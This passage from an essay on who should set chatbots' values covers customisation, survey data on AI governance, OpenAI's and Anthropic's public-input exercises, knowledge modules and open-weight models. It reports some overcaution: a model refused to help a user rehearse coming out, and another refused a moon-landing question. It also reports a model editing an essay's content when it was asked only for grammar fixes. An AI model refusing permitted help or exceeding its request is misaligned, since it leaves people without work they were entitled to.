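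Simo wrote that a few people may become attached to a model at the expense of their relationships or well-being. According to Simo, OpenAI's research found such cases to be extremely rare, but ChatGPT has so many users that even rare cases can add up to a large number.

Another reader replied to Simo that they hoped GPT-5.1 "leans more toward autonomy and adult agency than paternalism". This reader thought of ChatGPT as something like a friend, credited it with helping them recover from psychological abuse, and complained that OpenAI's recent safety measures often got in the way. A participant in the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed similarly complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, even though the participant was probably one of the vulnerable people its restrictions were meant to protect.

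In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, as part of an effort to "treat adult users like adults". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, noted that the company was then facing scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on mental health. Adults can have delusions too, so an age check can't replace protection for people in distress. A chatbot could tighten its limits only when a user shows signs of risk, which would leave most users unaffected. But it would then have to guess at people's mental states, which risks pigeonholing them.

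The last worry is that public debate becomes difficult if people no longer start from the same information. In an early test with GPT-3.5, Lazovich told the model an imagined user's political affiliation before asking factual questions about public figures. Left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures, though none of the users had asked for a flattering account of their own side.

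One answer is that a shared default has its own dangers, because whoever writes it shapes everybody's starting point. People who read different newspapers have long managed to argue with one another. But they generally know which paper they have bought, and Hall's proposal is based on this. Hall objects to chatbots that infer a user's politics and slant their answers without saying so. Hall's prototype gives everyone a neutral answer first, then offers answers from a choice of labelled political viewpoints.

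That would let users choose a slant while keeping some common ground. It also fits the Trump administration's guidance that developers shouldn't intentionally build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Hall admits that people might rarely click on the other viewpoints, and that a company writing them could produce caricatures. As one remedy, Hall suggests that companies write these viewpoints with the political groups concerned.

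### What people say they want

Few people ask for customisation unprompted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found requests for it in 12% of answers, and 1% of respondents explicitly opposed it. The 12% is imprecise because it includes people who only wanted a model to behave differently at work than in storytelling, a distinction the survey question had suggested. The two people who coded the answers also tended to interpret this category differently.

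About 18% of respondents said a chatbot shouldn't be biased or try to influence users' opinions, the most common objection to any trait. Respondents also wanted rules with exceptions that a single default can't accommodate, such as no abusive language "unless expressly requested". A few wanted to "tailor how restrictive AI is".

The respondents weren't choosing between settings, and people don't always mention what they take for granted. They were also all English-speaking online workers. Still, a neutral default that users can override fits their answers better than a fixed moral outlook or a chatbot that adopts the user's outlook without telling them.

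Strict guardrails are popular too. The Future of Free Speech surveyed people in 33 countries and found none where a majority supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Free-speech advocates can fairly reply that a majority's dislike of content is a poor reason to keep it from everyone else.

### Who should draw the bounds

OpenAI could be right that chatbots need bounds and still be the wrong body to set them, because it sells a chatbot itself.

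Altman blurred this distinction when he defended the plan for erotica by writing that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Being unelected is a good reason for the company not to settle such questions alone, but it doesn't show whether a limit on erotica is justified. Removing the limit would also be a decision made by an unelected company.

Kirk and colleagues divide decisions about what users can change into three tiers. Governments and international bodies set the first through law, which bans content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Companies set the second, for behaviour that is legal but risky for society or open to disagreement. One company might allow a model with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist ones. Users decide the rest, but neither they nor companies can permit what a higher tier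 forbids.

The scheme handles the worst content well, but it gives companies control over political outlook, one of the things people most reasonably disagree about. Kirk and colleagues accept that companies may set these limits for reasons of ethics, community norms, strategy or profit. The users' tier includes values in principle, but their examples of complete freedom are reading level, style and what the model remembers. A company could follow the scheme fully and offer users no more than ChatGPT's personalisation menu does.

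Governments would not necessarily handle the middle tier better. According to the FIRE article, Google restricted Gemini's answers about Prime Minister Narendra Modi for much of 2024, after the Indian government accused it of breaking the law with an answer about him. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a dilemma in the United States, where executives effectively decide the political direction of their models, but a government order to be neutral could become censorship.

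Surveys give only indirect guidance. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of the research organisation RAND asked whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll on who should oversee it. Fathom (2025), an AI policy organisation, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict controls on AI, asked similar questions.

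| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first; public-private and multinational partnerships were the most popular arrangements |
| Balara | 1,001 registered US voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
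| Fathom | Americans, 2025 | Whom they trust to govern AI | Independent experts 56%, tech companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | Who should determine the development of advanced AI | Tech companies fourth, behind two kinds of scientific organisation and government regulators |

The results vary with the options offered, and "users" was not among the leading answers to any of these questions, none of which asked specifically about a chatbot's values. Americans seem to distrust both of the obvious candidates, the government and companies. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February 2026 how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, 67% answered "not too much" or "none". The Next Web (2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly.

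*Aligned with who* summarises an older survey that asked about values directly, by asking 1,000 Americans which instructions a smarter-than-human AI should follow. Their top preference was for it to aim for the best outcome for society. Following its users' values ranked lower, and doing whatever the company wanted ranked last. This suggests support for limits on users, but not for letting the company set them. However, as *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* explains, the researchers ran the survey before ChatGPT's release, so few participants could have had much experience of asking a chatbot for advice.

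Who should set a limit on customisation may depend on what the limit is for. Legislators have the strongest claim when it protects people other than the user, who have no settings to change. When a user is in distress at three in the morning, only the company can act in time, and people expect it to take responsibility. *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a Canadian survey in which 56% held AI companies primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people, compared with 12% who blamed parents. This justifies giving companies some power to intervene, provided outsiders can check how they use it.

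Users can often set their own limits on flattery, as the novelist did. Nobody has an equally good claim to protect the common ground of public debate, though a neutral first answer judged fair by people on opposing sides would depend less on a company's own politics. None of these arguments gives OpenAI much authority over how the man weighs his mother's care against his career. It can require the chatbot to give him accurate information about care homes and to refuse to help him deceive or neglect her, and still leave that decision to him.

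## Other routes to influence over a model's values

Besides changing ChatGPT's settings, the man deciding about his mother's care could try to change the company's rules for everyone, add material other people have written, run his own model, or take his questions to another company. The five questions about control apply to these routes too: whether the advice changes, whether the change lasts, who wins a conflict, who can withdraw the option, and whether he can see and undo the effect.

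### Asking the public about the rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare the Model Spec with public opinion. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't have to read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices.

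OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for OpenAI's rules than it seems. As OpenAI points out, the model that ranked the answers had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have favoured ones that people like even where the Model Spec didn't clearly call for them. OpenAI also chose the prompts. And someone who prefers one answer about a conspiracy theory hasn't necessarily endorsed the rule behind it.

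Researchers and a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the rules. The researchers noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, but the company did not ask the participants whether the final versions were what they had meant.

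OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, lists three of the outcomes. OpenAI adopted a clarification that models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of party or politician, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to its audience, but OpenAI declined because this risked targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this but postponed it until better safeguards were in place, then announced in October 2025 that it would go ahead. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman compared the policy to R-rated films.

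In these three cases, OpenAI gave participants what they wanted, or promised to, only where it already agreed with them. OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content, since people ranking single answers had no cause to think about a campaign sending out millions of them. But participants' control can only be tested in cases where they and OpenAI want different things, and in the clearest of these OpenAI made the decision.

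OpenAI's procedures make this likely to continue. OpenAI says that the higher a rule's level of authority, the less likely public input is to change it. According to its March 2026 essay, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. The public can comment but has no vote, which is consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

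Even if the public did have the final say, individual users might not get the values they want. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for judging answers to 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while under another it should explain the Islamic context.

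The researchers also made a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. For the Senegal question, it leaves out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues describe all the criteria as the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A user with an unusual view could therefore take part in such an exercise and still end up with the majority's default. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several.

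### A model trained on public votes

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to train a model on principles chosen by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

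They did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, then gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement that 95% of one group and 50% of the other supported would score 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50). The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. Requiring support from both groups prevents the larger one from imposing a rule on the smaller one, but it also means neither can get a rule the other dislikes.

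The researchers trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well as the other model at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Public input can therefore change what a model says if the company trains on it.

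Huang and colleagues still made many of the decisions. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, discarded a suggestion that the AI should report illegal activity because the model could not do so, and reworded the remaining statements as training instructions. They kept 95 distinct ideas to match the 95 in Anthropic's constitution. They are open about these choices, and most seem sensible.

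A more serious limit is that the participants chose the principles but had no say in how to rank them when they conflicted. The researchers left those trade-offs to the model. The participants also had no way to make Anthropic use their constitution in Claude.

### Borrowing other people's knowledge

The Catholic daughter with the dying father had left the model to fill in the Church's teaching. She might do better to give it a longer text by someone who knows the subject.

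Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) built Knoll, a browser extension for sharing such texts, which they call knowledge modules. A module can be a Google document, a file on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a collection of passages clipped from the web. When the user sends a question to ChatGPT or Claude, Knoll compares it with the modules the user has switched on, picks the most relevant and pastes their contents in front of the question. The user doesn't see the added text in the chat, but a label under the answer shows which modules Knoll used and links to their sources. A hospital chaplain could write a module on when Catholics may refuse treatment, including the cases on which Catholic thinkers disagree, and the daughter could add it in a few clicks.

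Over two months, 203 people installed Knoll. They sent 14,378 queries, and Knoll added a module to 1,690 of them. Users made nine modules of their own, and most of the activity concerned university life, such as choosing courses or writing papers. The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with and without the added text on 100 of the queries that had used modules. Judges preferred the answer with the module 81.5% of the time when the question needed outside knowledge, and 54.8% of the time, which is close to chance, when the module was irrelevant.

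This is good evidence that shared text can improve a chatbot's answers to factual questions, but only indirect evidence about values, because nobody tested a module of moral principles. Such a module would reach the model as part of the user's message, so the company's rules would still outrank it, and the model might still fall back on its trained leanings. Knoll sends each module only once per conversation, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a module's effect may weaken as the conversation gets longer.

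A module can have too much influence as well as too little. One user asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar in an essay, Knoll added the assignment guidelines, and the model edited the essay's content. A module might similarly lead the model to lecture the daughter on moral theology when she asks how to read her father's medication chart.

Whoever writes a module also gains some influence over the people who import it. Some modules contained more than 150,000 words, so few users will read them in full, and one participant was unsure what an imported module contained. The researchers imagine a module that makes a chatbot recommend a particular brand of shoes. Users would easily notice that, but they might miss a slanted account of Catholic teaching.

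Users can switch a module off at any time. The same modules work with both ChatGPT and Claude, so the daughter could change chatbots and keep hers. But Knoll intercepts messages on their way to the company, so OpenAI or Anthropic could stop it from working by changing its own website.

### Several answers at once

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, published in October 2026, proposes making defaults easier to notice, and so to override, by having a chatbot answer as several personas. Its mock-up shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher side by side, with controls for the number of personas and how much they differ. In the man's case, one persona might start from what he owes his mother and another from what he would lose by giving up his job. Someone who asked about buying a puppy and got two conflicting answers would see that the question involved a value judgement.

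The proposal is a literature review without a user trial, and some of the research it describes is discouraging. In one study, several AI agents shifted people's opinions on contested topics more than a single agent did. If the personas all leaned the same way, they might be more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot while appearing more balanced. This could easily happen, since the same model would usually write all the answers. The review also cites evidence that prompted personas can drift noticeably within about eight turns.

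Users' influence would depend largely on who chose the personas. The review describes a range from a "curated newsstand", where users pick from sets that designers have prepared, to a system where users write their own. The newsstand would offer a more informative menu than ChatGPT's, but users could still choose only from what designers had prepared. Letting users write the personas would give them more say, though they might invite only the kinds of disagreement they find comfortable.

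### Running a model of one's own

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computer. No company can add a system prompt to that copy, change it or withdraw it. The user can also train the weights further, which no setting in ChatGPT allows.

The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on its size. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 4 if the user compresses each weight to half a byte. Many ordinary laptops can handle the compressed version. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 35 gigabytes even when compressed, and the largest models need specialised machines. Running a small model takes little more than installing free software and downloading a file, but its advice on difficult questions will usually be worse than ChatGPT's.

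Training takes more skill. The user needs a powerful graphics processor, which they can rent, and a large set of examples of the behaviour they want. Language models can write many of these examples, as they did for the sarcastic and loving personas. The user also has to test the result, because training for one quality can damage another. When the Oxford researchers trained models to be warmer, the models became less accurate.

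However, they can adapt existing rules instead of writing their own from scratch. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain, so the man could copy it, change how it treats questions about family duty, and use his version to judge training examples. Huang and colleagues also published their data and the code for turning votes into a constitution.

But a downloaded model already has values. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes a study which found that 19 language models systematically reflected their creators' ideology. In another study it cites, researchers compared four models with survey answers from Egypt and the United States. The models leaned towards American and Western views, even when prompted in the country's main language. An Egyptian who ran one of these models at home would avoid the company's rules, but the model would still lean towards those views.

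Further training can weaken a leaning like this, but the *Value Drifts* experiments suggest that it may not reverse the leaning. Starting from a model that hasn't been post-trained may help, because the review cites evidence that such models represent a wider range of human values. The user must then train the model to behave like an assistant, however.

The main objection to publishing weights is that people who can change a model's values can also remove its protections against serious harm, and the developer can't recall the copies.

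For someone with the necessary skill, this route still comes closest to control. No company rules take priority over the user's instructions, and the model stays the same until the user changes it. The user can also check more easily what an instruction does. If they hold the random element in the model's answers constant and ask the same question with and without the instruction, they can be confident that any difference comes from the instruction. If training goes wrong, they can return to the original file.

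### Leaving for a competitor

Most people will find it much easier to switch to another company's chatbot. If models reflect the ideology of their creators, switching can change the advice a user gets in ways that ChatGPT's personality menu probably can't. The same custom instructions may not have the same effect in the new product. In the *VALUEFLOW* tests, for example, Grok-4 adopted values that Claude resisted. The new company also has its own rules, which it can change, so the user has chosen different values without gaining control over them.

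The threat of users leaving can influence a company, though. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then quickly reversed the decision. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* attributes the reversal to an overwhelming number of requests from paying customers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of these subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model, and some preferred the way GPT-4o talked.

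When OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate demand, because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model. Still, the second removal was easier, perhaps because far fewer people were using it.

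OpenAI partly justified the removal by citing improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Yet OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT on March 11. Anyone who switched to GPT-5.1 on the last day had to switch again within four weeks. Developers could still use the retired models through OpenAI's API, which connects software to its models, but that is little help to people who only use the app.

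People who had shaped GPT-4o with instructions and months of conversation could keep that text, but not the model weights that had turned it into a familiar persona, because OpenAI owned the weights.

A company could also sell a whole service. On Character.AI, for example, users create characters to talk to. They can write a character's name, history and way of speaking, but a new owner would decide which model plays the character and what rules it follows. A user could copy the description into another chatbot, but a different model would interpret it.

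| Route | Does the advice change? | Does the change last? | Who wins a conflict? | Who writes the options, and who can withdraw them? | Can the user see and undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public input into company rules | Yes, for everyone, if the company trains on it | Until the company revises its rules or model | The company | The public makes suggestions; the company decides | Can read published rules, but can't undo them alone |
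| Shared modules | Yes on factual questions; untested on moral ones | May fade in a long conversation | Company rules, and possibly the model's leanings | Other users write them; the chatbot company could block the tool | Yes, but long modules are hard to check |
| Several personas at once | The user gets competing advice; no trial yet | Personas may drift | The user picks between answers, within company rules | Designers, users or communities, depending on the system | Disagreement is visible; a shared bias may not be |
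| Own open-weight model | Yes, especially with further training | Until the user changes the model | The user over company rules, but trained leanings may persist | The developer makes the original; the user can change it and keep a copy | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Switching to a competitor | Often | Until the new company changes its model | The new company | The new company | Can compare answers, but the old model may be gone |
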